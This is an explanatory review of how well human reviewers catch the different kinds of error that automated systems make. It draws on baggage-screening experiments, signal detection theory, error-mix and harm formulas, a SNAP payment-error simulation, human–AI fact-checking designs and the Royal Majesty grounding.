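# How well people catch different kinds of error made by automated systems

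## Kinds of automated error and what a reviewer gets to see

Human review of an automated system means that a person checks what the system produces, or watches it run, and can correct or overrule it. Airports, hospitals, welfare offices and software companies use it, and the EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk AI. Systems make several kinds of error, and a person who is good at catching one kind may hardly ever catch another, sometimes because they never see it. A single figure, such as "reviewers catch 80% of errors", doesn't show these differences.

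In cabin-baggage screening, an explosives detection system examines the X-ray image of each bag and draws a red frame around any area that might contain explosive material. In some countries, the officer at the screen then decides whether the alarm is correct. If the officer suspects a prohibited article, the bag goes to a colleague, who tests it for traces of explosive or opens it. *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) reports that advanced systems of this type detect 75–90% of bombs and have a false-alarm rate of 6–20%.

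A scanner gives a false alarm when it draws a frame on a bag with nothing dangerous in it, and it misses when it leaves a bomb unframed. Huegli and colleagues call it a miscue when the frame surrounds something harmless while a real threat lies elsewhere in the same bag. They tested 112 professional screeners, and analysed data from 99, on simulated bags in which the scanner looked only for explosives while the screeners also had to find guns and knives. Screeners missed more knives when the scanner produced miscues. The experimenters had told them beforehand that a frame could be wrong in this way, so ignorance doesn't explain the result. A likelier explanation is that the red frame distracted them from the knives, which are already hard to spot.

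### Errors that are not yes or no

A baggage scanner's output is a yes or no about a place in a picture, but much automated output has a different form. A program that reads invoices can find a figure but report it wrongly, returning 1,540 where the paper has 1,450. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* covers this sort of checking in two online experiments, in which participants validated information that an AI system had extracted. A benefits system can read every figure correctly and still apply the wrong rule, for instance by counting a lodger as a member of the household. A coding tool can deliver a program that runs and passes its tests but corrupts one record in ten thousand. This is a silent error, one that comes with no warning, failed check or other outward sign.

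These errors take different amounts of knowledge and work to catch. To catch the wrong invoice total, the reviewer needs the invoice and a few seconds. To catch the misapplied rule, they need to know the rule and the facts of the household, and the payment figure itself may look ordinary. Catching the defect in the program may mean redoing much of the work.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues, such as outputs that break a rule of the field, outputs that depart from the expected distribution, and mismatches between an output and a valid outside benchmark. A reviewer has to have access to the cue, notice it and interpret it correctly. Comparing the two numbers gives the reviewer a cue to the invoice error. A silent error produces no cue until someone examines the work itself, so a more attentive reviewer with the same screen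 would probably do little better at catching it.

### Which cases reach the reviewer

An organisation also has to choose a review arrangement, the rule that decides which outputs a person sees. One option is to show reviewers only flagged cases. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), a report on a research seminar, also describes monitoring every output, monitoring selected samples, and monitoring at the request of an affected person.

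A reviewer who sees only what a system flags cannot catch its misses. In one condition of the baggage experiment, screeners judged 534 images, 64 of which contained a bomb. The scanner framed 48 of the bags with bombs and 32 bags that held nothing prohibited, leaving 454 unframed. The screeners saw all the bags. If a perfect reviewer had seen only the 80 framed ones, they could have cleared all 32 false alarms, but they would still have missed 16 bombs because those were in unframed bags.

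This affects how to read a catch rate, the share of the system's errors of a given kind that reviewers detect. In this example, the catch rate for misses is undefined (zero out of zero) if it counts only the errors the reviewer was shown, and zero out of sixteen if it counts all the system's errors. A claim that reviewers at such a desk "catch 95% of errors" can therefore only be about false alarms.

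A miscued bag does carry a flag, so it reaches a reviewer of flagged cases, although for the wrong reason. Besides clear instructions for screeners, Huegli and colleagues suggest that airports consider sending every bag with an alarm straight to the second officer, without asking the first to judge the frame. The scanner's error misleads a person at the screen, but an officer who opens the bag has a fair chance of finding the knife. Sending bags straight to the second officer is a sensible proposal, though they did not test it.

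A system can also flag cases for review without raising an alarm. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes classifiers that propose a set of possible answers, guaranteed to include the correct one with at least a chosen probability. The system decides alone when the set has one answer, and a person chooses among the answers when it has several. For certain tasks, this gives more accurate decisions than letting the person choose freely. But if the only answer in a set is wrong, nobody reviews it, and the error isn't counted in the person's catch rate.

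Random sampling gives every error the same chance of being reviewed, whatever its kind, but reviewers never see most errors. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors in a random 5% sample stops 4% of all errors. The sample also lets reviewers estimate how often the system goes wrong, including how often it misses something it should have flagged, because unflagged outputs are as likely to be selected as flagged ones.

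Of these arrangements, only full review lets a person check every output. Even then, the system's output influences the person. Eye-tracking research that Huegli and colleagues cite found that people mainly inspect the marked areas. Psychologists call it automation bias when people rely on a system's output instead of checking for themselves. This leads to omission errors (overlooking what the system missed) and commission errors (following its wrong advice).

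### Counting catches and wrongful overrides

For any output that a reviewer does see, there are four possible results:

| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Correct acceptance | Wrongful override |
| **Output is wrong** | Undetected error | Caught error |

The catch rate is the number of caught errors divided by all wrong outputs (the bottom row). The wrongful-override rate is the number of wrongful overrides divided by all right outputs (the top row). Neither rate can be calculated from the other, and a catch rate alone is almost meaningless, because a reviewer who rejects everything without looking has a catch rate of 100%.

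Wrongful overrides, in which a person rejects a right output, can also be serious. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners with simulated scanners of varying reliability. When the scanner raised a false alarm on 20% of harmless bags, only about three alarms in ten were true, and screeners ignored roughly half of the true alarms on difficult targets, clearing bags that contained bombs.

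Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, gives a way of separating a reviewer's ability from their inclination to object. It assumes that each case produces some amount of evidence in the reviewer's mind, that wrong outputs produce more of it on average than right ones, and that the two distributions overlap. The reviewer objects whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

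d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. "Hit" and "false alarm" refer to the reviewer's own answers. When the task is to spot wrong outputs, the hit rate is the catch rate and the false-alarm rate is the wrongful-override rate. A reviewer who objects readily has a negative c, and one who tends to accept has a positive c.

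Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives two cases from a memory test that apply directly to reviewers of automated output. If reviewer A rejects 84% of wrong outputs and 16% of right ones, then d′, which measures the ability to tell right from wrong, is 1 − (−1) = 2, and c, which measures the tendency to object, is −½[1 + (−1)] = 0. Reviewer B rejects 98% of wrong outputs and 50% of right ones. Since z(0.98) is about 2, d′ is again about 2, but c is about −1, meaning that B discriminates as well as A but objects more often. Given 1,000 outputs of which 50 are wrong, A catches 42 errors and wrongly overrides 152 good outputs, while B catches 49 and wrongly overrides 475. Whether B's seven extra catches justify 323 extra overrides depends on how much harm an error does, which d′ and c don't measure.

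The separation is less clean than the formulas suggest. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 screeners inspect bags under normal instructions and again under instructions to report more readily. Their d′ went down, although nothing about their eyesight or training had changed. A possible reason is that some prohibited items are much harder to see than others, which makes the evidence from dangerous bags more spread out than the evidence from harmless ones, whereas d′ assumes equal spread. An alternative measure allows for the difference:

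dₐ = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the spread for harmless bags divided by the spread for dangerous ones. With s set to 0.6, the measure stayed constant in the experiment. Reviewers A and B no longer score the same under this formula, with A at about 1.9 and B at about 2.5. A reviewer who faces several kinds of system error at once, some obvious and some nearly invisible, is plausibly like a screener facing easy and hard items, so a single d′ for that reviewer deserves the same suspicion.

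### Rare errors

If a system works well, its errors are rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage task in which cutting the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% made people miss targets four times as often. Experience doesn't eliminate the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and lists trained radiologists and airport screeners among those affected.

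Signal detection theory helps explain why people miss rare targets. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications between searches where targets were rare (1–30% of trials) and searches where about half the trials had one. Rarity shifted the criterion towards "nothing there" by 1.8 standard deviations but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. So people can still tell a target from a non-target about as well, but they want more evidence before reporting one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that searchers also look at fewer objects and answer "absent" faster when targets are rare.

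The direction of the shift looks reliable, but the figure of 1.8 is probably too high for most workplaces. Smaller studies in the collection tended to find larger shifts, which can be a sign of selective publication. The shift was also larger when the experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, and few jobs offer that feedback.

These findings concern searches for objects in pictures, and how far they apply to checking invoices or code is an open question. If they do apply, two equally recognisable kinds of error could have different catch rates just because one occurs every hour and the other twice a year. The effect of how often errors occur is also a reason to be careful with absolute figures from experiments. In the baggage study by Huegli and colleagues, 24% of the images contained a prohibited article, while Caruso and colleagues put the share in real airport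 checks well below 1%. This difference affects the comparison between scanners with and without miscues less than it affects any hit rate.

### What "effective" oversight means

Policy documents usually call review "human oversight". The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), warns that merely including a human is unlikely to stop a system from producing harmful outcomes. Sterz and colleagues give four conditions that the overseer must meet. The overseer needs causal power (they can change the outcome), epistemic access (they know enough about the situation and what to do about it), self-control (they can decide on an action and carry it through, which a very dull job may prevent) and fitting intentions. The officer who sees only flagged bags may have enough causal power but has no epistemic access to the system's misses.

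Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to mitigate an AI system's risks sufficiently, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three levels of oversight. In handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person intervenes on bad outputs and leaves good ones alone, well enough that human and machine together do better than either would separately. A catch rate measures error detection, but synergy also depends on how often people wrongly override good outputs. And if effectiveness is judged by harm, a missed bomb should count for more than a needless bag search, but a catch rate pooled over both kinds of error counts them equally.

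*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) centres on error detection and analyses it with signal detection theory, which separates a reviewer's sensitivity to errors from their tendency to report them. It counts both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. An inaccurate output can usually be checked against a fact, such as whether a bag held a bomb. To judge whether an output is unfair, someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. Suppose a hiring system shortlists equally qualified men and women at the same rate, but shortlists fewer women overall because fewer women meet the requirements. One standard counts this result as correct and another counts it as an error, so the reviewer's catch rate depends on which standard is chosen, even if the reviewer does nothing differently.

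Unfairness can also be invisible in any single case, so a reviewer who goes through applications one at a time may see every output and still miss the pattern. Gaube and colleagues recommend monitoring fairness between groups across many decisions, separately from correcting individual outputs in real time. Measurements of how well people detect unfairness are at an early stage. In *Detecting Gender Discrimination*, Jakob and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers have often used signal detection to talk about judgments of discrimination. They present their own work as a first step towards using it to analyse data.

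## Models of human review: when one catch rate is enough

How many errors survive human review depends on how many the system makes, how many of those reach a reviewer, and how many the reviewer then catches. For one kind of error, let e be the number of errors, s the share that reach a reviewer, and h the catch rate on that share. The reviewer sees s·e errors and catches h·s·e of them, which leaves e(1 − s·h). Adding this up over every kind of error gives

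errors left over = Σ e(1 − s·h)

Suppose a system makes 100 errors, and reviewers see every output (s = 1) but catch 90% of false alarms and only 40% of misses.

| The system's errors | False alarms caught | Misses caught | Pooled catch rate | Errors left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 false alarms, 20 misses | 72 | 8 | 80% | 20 |
| 20 false alarms, 80 misses | 18 | 32 | 50% | 50 |

The reviewers are equally good in both rows. Only the error mix differs, and it can change whenever someone adjusts a detector to raise fewer alarms. A manager who saw the pooled catch rate fall from 80% to 50% might wrongly conclude that the reviewers had got worse.

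Now suppose that the same reviewers see only flagged cases, so every false alarm reaches them (s = 1) but no miss does (s = 0). If the system makes 80 false alarms and 20 misses, they catch 72 errors and leave 28. If it makes 20 false alarms and 80 misses, they catch 18 and leave 82. In both cases they catch 90% of the errors that reach them, but 72% of all the system's errors in the first case and 18% in the second.

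Because s and h multiply, raising one has little effect when the other is near zero. At this desk, where reviewers see only flagged outputs, training that raised the catch rate on misses from 40% to 80% would stop no additional errors. If the reviewers also saw a random 10% of the unflagged outputs, they would stop 4% of the misses before the training and 8% after it.

### Costs and wrongful overrides

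The formula counts errors, and an organisation usually cares about harm. To estimate harm, give each kind of error a cost w. Then add the cost of wrongful overrides: if reviewers see n right outputs, wrongly reject a share o of them, and do damage v each time, the total is

harm = Σ w·e(1 − s·h) + v·n·o

Suppose two teams each review 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are right, 80 are false alarms and 20 are misses. Team P, from the example above, wrongly overrides 2% of the right outputs. Team Q catches 80% of both kinds of error and wrongly overrides 10% of the right outputs. Both have a pooled catch rate of 80%. P leaves 8 false alarms and 12 misses uncaught and wrongly overrides 18 right outputs, while Q leaves 16 false alarms and 4 misses uncaught and wrongly overrides 90.

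If each remaining false alarm and each wrongful override does 1 unit of harm and each remaining miss does w units, P's total harm is 26 + 12w and Q's is 106 + 4w. The totals are equal when w is 10. Q does less than half as much harm as P when w is 50 (306 against 626), but P does less when w is 5 (86 against 126). The two teams have the same pooled catch rate whatever the value of w, so that rate can't be used to choose between them.

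Errors of the same kind can also differ in how much harm they do. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, consider a tool that makes its users miss slightly more of a rare, difficult class of targets and fewer of a common class. Total misses go down, but total harm can go up if missing the difficult targets does the most damage. In medicine, they add, a tool can lower the risk for the average patient while raising it for patients of a certain age or ethnic group.

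We can combine the harms into a single figure by calculating the share of potential harm that reviewers prevent. If a miss counts as 50 units of harm and we ignore overrides, P prevents 44% of the harm and Q prevents 80%. This figure is much better than the pooled catch rate, but people must first agree on how to weigh the harms, and it still changes with the error mix.

### Conditions for using a single figure

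A pooled catch rate is an average of the separate catch rates, weighted by each kind's share of the errors that reach reviewers. With two kinds of error, the difference between the pooled rate in a test and the pooled rate in use is therefore

(change in one kind's share) × (its catch rate − the other kind's catch rate)

In the table above, the share of false alarms fell by 60 points and the catch rates differed by 50 points, so the pooled rate fell by 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 points. The pooled rate stays the same if reviewers catch both kinds of error equally often, or if the error mix is the same in the test and in use. With three or more kinds, the effects of changes in the mix can also cancel out by chance, but this isn't reliable.

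When the mix of two kinds of error changes, a pooled catch rate is off by the difference between their catch rates multiplied by the shift in the mix. This product is often small, which is the best argument for using a single rate. If the catch rates are 10 percentage points apart and the mix shifts by 10 points, the pooled rate is off by one point, which is less than the random error in most tests of reviewers.

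A single catch rate also works well for comparing reviewers on a fixed set of cases. If twenty people review the same outputs, the mix of errors can't explain why one catches more than another. The same is true when a team is tested on the same cases before and after a change to its software. The ranking may not hold for a different mix, unless one reviewer is better at every kind of error. Suppose one reviewer catches 70% of both false alarms and misses, while another catches 90% of false alarms and 40% of misses. The second catches more errors overall when there are 80 false alarms and 20 misses (80% against 70%), but fewer when there are 20 false alarms and 80 misses (50% against 70%).

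The error mix has to be the same among the errors that reach reviewers, so a new review arrangement can break the match even if the system stays the same. The formula also treats h as fixed, but people become more inclined to decide that nothing is there when targets are rare. A test with the right proportions of each kind of error but ten times as many errors per hundred outputs could therefore overstate the catch rate for every kind.

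Separate catch rates for each kind of error are less prone to these problems, because anyone who has them can recalculate the pooled rate for a new mix of errors. Reporting them takes little extra work, since whoever computes a pooled rate already has a list of known errors and can sort it by kind before averaging. However, the rates for rare kinds will be imprecise.

### When people and machines find the same cases hard

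People often estimate how safe a reviewed system is by multiplying two failure rates. If the machine fails on 10% of cases and the person on 30%, both should fail on 3%. This is right only if the failures are independent. Suppose instead that there are two equally common types of case:

| Type of case | Machine fails | Person fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2% | 10% | 0.2% |
| Hard | 18% | 50% | 9% |
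| Average | 10% | 30% | 4.6% |

Within each type the failures are independent, so multiplying along a row is correct. Multiplying the averages gives 3%, while the true rate of joint failure is 4.6%, about half as much again. The gap is the covariance between the two failure rates across cases:

P(both fail) = (machine's average failure rate) × (person's average failure rate) + covariance

The covariance is the average, across types, of the product of each type's distances from the two averages. Easy cases are 8 points below the machine's average and 20 points below the person's, and hard cases are 8 and 20 points above. Both products are 0.08 × 0.20, so the covariance is 0.016, or 1.6 points.

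The catch rate is lower too, because nine out of ten machine failures in this example are on hard cases. The person catches 54% of the machine's failures, despite getting 70% of all cases right. Testing reviewers on ordinary cases would therefore overstate how well they catch the machine's errors. If the person instead failed on 50% of the cases that are easy for the machine and 10% of those that are hard for it, the covariance would be negative, and the person and the machine would both fail on only 1.4% of cases.

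The idea comes from software engineering. Builders of critical systems sometimes have separate teams write two programs for the same job, hoping that one will work when the other fails. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed that independently developed programs still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others for every team. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this model to teams that use different development methods. An input that is hard under one method may be easy under another, so two programs can in theory fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

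*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an artificial example of how misleading it can be to assume that failures are independent. An average program fails on 0.58% of inputs, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 0.003%. The true figure is 0.37%, more than a hundred times higher, because all the failures fall within the same 1% of inputs. The paper also reviews an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. Joint failures were far more common than independence would allow, yet groups of three versions that decided by majority were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. A second check can therefore be well worth having even when failures are dependent, but its value has to be measured.

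Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, brought this analysis to breast screening, where a computer tool marks suspicious areas on an X-ray and a specialist decides whether to recall the patient. If the specialist searches the X-ray alone before looking at the marks, the covariance formula fits the search. If they look at both together, the marks can influence them. Strigini and colleagues therefore give the specialist two failure rates for each class of case, one for when the tool marks the cancer and one for when it doesn't. Their example uses invented but realistic numbers:

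| Class of cancer | Share in trial | Share in use | Tool misses it | Specialist misses it if marked | Specialist misses it if unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 20% | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

With these rates, the specialist and the tool together miss 23.5% of cancers in the trial and 18.9% in use. The same rates imply that the specialist catches 39% of the cancers the tool misses in the trial and 54% in use, although neither the specialist nor the tool has changed. Every error in this calculation is a miss, so reporting misses separately from false alarms would not be enough. The misses also need to be divided into classes, each containing cases that are about equally hard to catch.

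By the same numbers, improving the tool would help more on difficult cancers than on easy ones. Cutting its misses on easy cancers to a tenth lowers the joint miss rate in use only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because specialists do nearly as well on easy cancers when the tool doesn't mark them. The same cut on difficult cancers lowers the rate to 17.1%. These calculations assume that the specialist's reactions stay the same, but a much better tool might make people less attentive. Strigini and colleagues warn that the assumption is safe only for small changes.

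### A simulation of food-aid payments

A recent simulation includes several kinds of error but uses one catch rate for all of them. The US food-aid programme SNAP pays benefits that depend on a household's income, expenses and circumstances. From October 2027, a state whose payment error rate is 6% or more will have to pay part of the cost of benefits. This rate also pools different errors, adding overpayments to underpayments and dividing the sum by total benefits.

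*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses federal audit records from 2024 to simulate ways of checking cases before benefits are paid. In one design, an AI system reads each case file and flags possible errors for an experienced reviewer. In another, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and reviewers search the riskiest. A third design combines the two, with reviewers checking the flags first and then searching cases that have none. The AI determines what reaches the reviewer, but most of the errors come from caseworkers, applicants and agency computers.

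Chohlas-Wood assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the file, such as a wage miscopied from a pay stub, and none of the errors that leave no trace there, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. Reviewers then correct 80% of the real errors flagged, whatever their kind. In the formula, s is 0.8 for visible errors and 0 for hidden ones, and h is 0.8 for all flagged errors.

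Of the 48 contiguous states and the District of Columbia, 27 start at or above the 6% threshold. The table gives the number that each design brings below it when reviewers correct a different share of flagged errors:

| Reviewers' success on flagged errors | AI flags only | Combined design |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 17 | 24 |
| 80% (main case) | 19 | 26 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

Chohlas-Wood also kept reviewers at 80% and varied the share of visible errors the AI flags, again from 60% to 100%. With AI flags only, the results were again 17 and 21, because s·h in the formula is 0.48 at the low end and 0.80 at the high end whichever factor changes. The combined design is a little less sensitive to missed flags than to failed corrections, with low-end results of 25 and 24 respectively, because a case without a flag can still get an ordinary search, while a flagged case gets no further search after the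 reviewer has checked its flags.

Changing which kinds of error the AI could detect made a much bigger difference. With AI flags only, 14 jurisdictions fell below the threshold when the AI detected a narrow set of errors, and 27 did when it could also detect information that applicants had left out. In the main simulation, hidden errors keep Massachusetts above 6% even after reviewers run out of detectable ones.

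The simulation is good evidence about coverage and cost but weak evidence about whether a single catch rate is enough, because Chohlas-Wood always applied the same correction rate to every kind of error, even when varying it from 80%. Suppose reviewers corrected 95% of flagged copying errors but only 50% of flagged misapplications of policy. A state where two-thirds of the flagged errors were copying errors would correct 80% of them, as in the main case, and a state with the opposite mix would correct 65%. A pilot that recorded corrections by cause would show whether correction rates differ in this way.

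The simulation also leaves out wrongful overrides. A false flag takes five minutes of the reviewer's time but never leads them to change a correct payment. In practice, some reviewers would make that mistake, and some applicants would have to send in more documents because of a false flag. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges this burden on applicants but doesn't simulate it.

### A "sufficient statistic" for human decisions

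Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, make a more ambitious case for summarising what people do. They consider a designer who has an AI system's estimate of the probability that each statement is true. The designer can let the AI decide or pass the statement to a person, and can choose how much of the estimate to show the person. There are infinitely many such designs, so they can't all be tested.

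Their answer is a function, V(x), which is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after learning that the AI puts its probability of being true at x. The AI's estimates must be calibrated, meaning that 70% of the statements given a probability of 0.7 are true. Following the AI is then right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. When the designer may automate decisions, and V has the shape found in their experiment, the best design passes a statement to a person if V(x) is at least that high and automates the rest. The designer predicts a design's accuracy by averaging its accuracy at each x, weighted by how often that x occurs. Even this summary of human performance is a whole curve, which the designer combines with the mix of cases, much as the formula for remaining errors combines catch rates with error counts.

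V is "sufficient", meaning that the designer needs to know nothing else about people to find the most accurate design. This assumes that the AI's message affects a person's accuracy only through the probability it conveys, not through its wording or the spread of estimates behind the number. A person told "0.7" must do equally well whether the AI's estimate was exactly 0.7 or was equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The assumption allows for people who make less effort when the AI is confident, and for some who weigh evidence badly. Because of the dependence problem, it usually fails if the person's information overlaps with the AI's in ways that the truth of the statement doesn't explain.

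Agarwal and colleagues tested the approach on fact-checking in 2024. In the first stage, 1,501 online participants each judged 30 statements from a database based on Wikipedia, with the help of an estimate from OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, and would have been right 73.3% of the time if they had just followed the AI. But when the AI's estimate was 0.5, they were right 62% of the time, against 50% for the AI. When its estimate was below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than the AI.

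The second stage used new participants to test five designs, including these four:

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its estimate | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 73.5% | 72.3% |
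| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 67.3% | 68.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 points, even though most of the designs hadn't been tried before. The largest gap was for people working without the AI's estimates, who did better than predicted. Agarwal and colleagues think this is probably because statements on which the AI is confident are also slightly easier for people. Human and AI assessments were only weakly correlated here, at 0.20 for false statements and 0.13 for true ones, but the correlation could easily be stronger for X-rays or code.

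V does not separate kinds of error. It counts accepting a false statement and rejecting a true one as the same mistake:

V(x) = x × P(person says "true" if it is true) + (1 − x) × P(person says "false" if it is false)

Both probabilities on the right are for statements with an AI estimate of x. Suppose the estimate is 0.9, so the AI leans towards "true" and is wrong one time in ten. A person who catches 40% of its errors and wrongly overrides it on 10% of true statements has a V of 0.85, as does a person who catches 85% of its errors and wrongly overrides it on 15% of true statements. If accepting a falsehood is much worse than rejecting a truth, the second person is far more useful, but V doesn't reflect this. Agarwal and colleagues let the designer replace accuracy with another goal, as long as the outcome is measurable and the same assumption holds for it. A designer could therefore weight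 the two mistakes differently, but would have to record them separately to estimate the new curve.

Agarwal and colleagues' forecast for newer AI has the same limit. With web access, GPT-5.6 Sol classified 86.4% of a sample of statements correctly. They predict 86.7% accuracy for the best division of labour, and 83.0% if people decided every case with Sol's estimate in view, assuming that people respond to it as they did to GPT-4o's. At 83.0%, wrongful overrides would outnumber caught errors by 34 per 1,000 statements. People could produce that result by catching none of Sol's 136 errors and wrongly overriding it 34 times, or by catching 100 errors and wrongly overriding it 134 times.

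## Laboratory studies of alarms and monitoring

On 10 June 1995, in clear weather and calm seas, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground on a shoal near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, with 1,509 people on board. Its officers thought it was about 17 nautical miles further east. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), describes how the crew missed an error that had begun the day before.

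Less than an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to its GPS antenna came loose. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's current position from its last known position, speed and heading. The estimate ignored the wind and current that were slowly pushing the ship west. The receiver chirped for one second when it switched, and from then on its small screen showed the letters "SOL" and "DR". It also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's software didn't read that mark. The autopilot steered by the wrong positions for more than 33 hours.

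Although the letters stayed on the screen the whole time, this was in practice close to a silent error. The officers plotted the ship's position from the GPS every hour and knew what the letters meant, but they all testified that they hadn't seen them. The radar map on the main console showed the ship on its planned track.

Most of the checks on board depended on the same faulty data. The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoned position, and a loud alarm would sound if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Both positions now came from the same speed and heading readings, so they agreed. The hourly positions on the chart agreed too, since the officers had taken them from the GPS. Multiplying the failure rates of such checks, as if they were independent, would have made the ship look far safer than it was. The ship also carried a separate radio navigation system, Loran-C,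 which gave the right position at the site of the grounding, but the NTSB concluded that the officers hadn't deliberately compared it with the GPS. Someone had also left the depth alarm at zero, the setting for harbours.

As the ship neared land, the officers explained away what they saw. One thought a radar echo came from the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, but it probably came from another buoy about 15 miles away. The officer who relieved him never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had, partly because the GPS showed the ship on track. Lookouts reported red lights to him, and later blue and white water dead ahead, but he took no action.

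The NTSB blamed overreliance on automation, poor training, poor design and this officer's failure to respond. It also thought the crew had come to treat the loud alarm as their main sign of trouble. The alarm had usually sounded in earlier GPS failures, so its silence was reassuring.

Researchers can't calculate a catch rate from one accident, because another crew that noticed the letters and switched to Loran-C would not have run aground, and nobody would have investigated. To count catches as well as failures, researchers put errors into simulated systems and record what people do.

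### Watching for what an aid misses

In the 1980s, the US Federal Aviation Administration planned to give air traffic controllers software that would warn them of possible collisions. One worry was that controllers would stop looking for conflicts the software missed. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, tested this on 40 students, who each watched 16 simulated aircraft for two hours. The students had to spot pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path, and any aircraft whose altitude reading had changed to three Xs.

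Half of the students had an aid that announced the pairs but not the Xs. The experimenters told them that it would probably miss a few. It missed two, one early in the session and one near the end, and the students had 90 seconds to notice each. The other students faced the same conflicts without an aid:

| | Early conflict | Late conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Aid missed it | 20 of 20 caught, in 28.2 seconds on average | 15 of 20 caught, in 26.0 seconds |
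| No aid | 20 of 20 caught, in 14.1 seconds | 16 of 20 caught, in 23.9 seconds |

Overall, the aided students caught 35 of the 40 missed conflicts and the unaided students caught 36. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that the results didn't support their prediction that an aid would make people less efficient at detection. But the students with the aid took twice as long to notice the early conflict, a statistically significant difference. Whether this delay counts as harm depends on the time limit, since noticing a conflict after 28 seconds is a success if the limit is 90 seconds but might be a failure if it is 20.

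The Xs may also have protected the aided students. They appeared in place of the altitude numbers, so students looking for them kept looking at the numbers they needed to compare. An aid that covered both tasks might have given students less reason to look. With only 20 students in each group, a moderate difference in catch rates could easily have gone undetected.

Having other duties seems to greatly affect how well people catch automation's errors. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the ones it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes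 for others.

After about 20 minutes, people working with a routine of constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently, and changes in reliability made no difference. This may explain why the air traffic students, who only had to watch the radar screen, did so well. A catch rate measured on people with one task may therefore overestimate how often people with three tasks catch failures.

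In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured omission and commission errors in the same people. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and reporting when they passed points on a map. There were 100 gauge and map events. Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. It was right on 88 events, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

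| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid got right | 94% | 82% |
| Responses to the 6 events that the aid missed | 59% | 97% |
| Wrong instructions not followed, out of 6 | 35% | – |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 89% | 84% |

The students without the aid missed almost none of the six events that the aid failed to announce, so the events weren't hard to notice. Those with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events and followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions. Only one person followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23% followed all six. People with the aid caught about 59% of the unannounced events and 35% of the wrong instructions, so their pooled catch rate of 47% describes neither kind of error well.

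Even so, the aid helped overall. The aided group gave about 11 more correct responses than the unaided group on the 88 ordinary events and about six fewer on the other twelve. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, summarise a comparison of this sort by saying that people without an aid outperformed those with a very reliable but imperfect one. In Skitka's report, the unaided group did better on the events the aid got wrong but worse in total. The rows of the table are not fully comparable, because any response to a missed event counted as noticing it, while ordinary events required the correct response.

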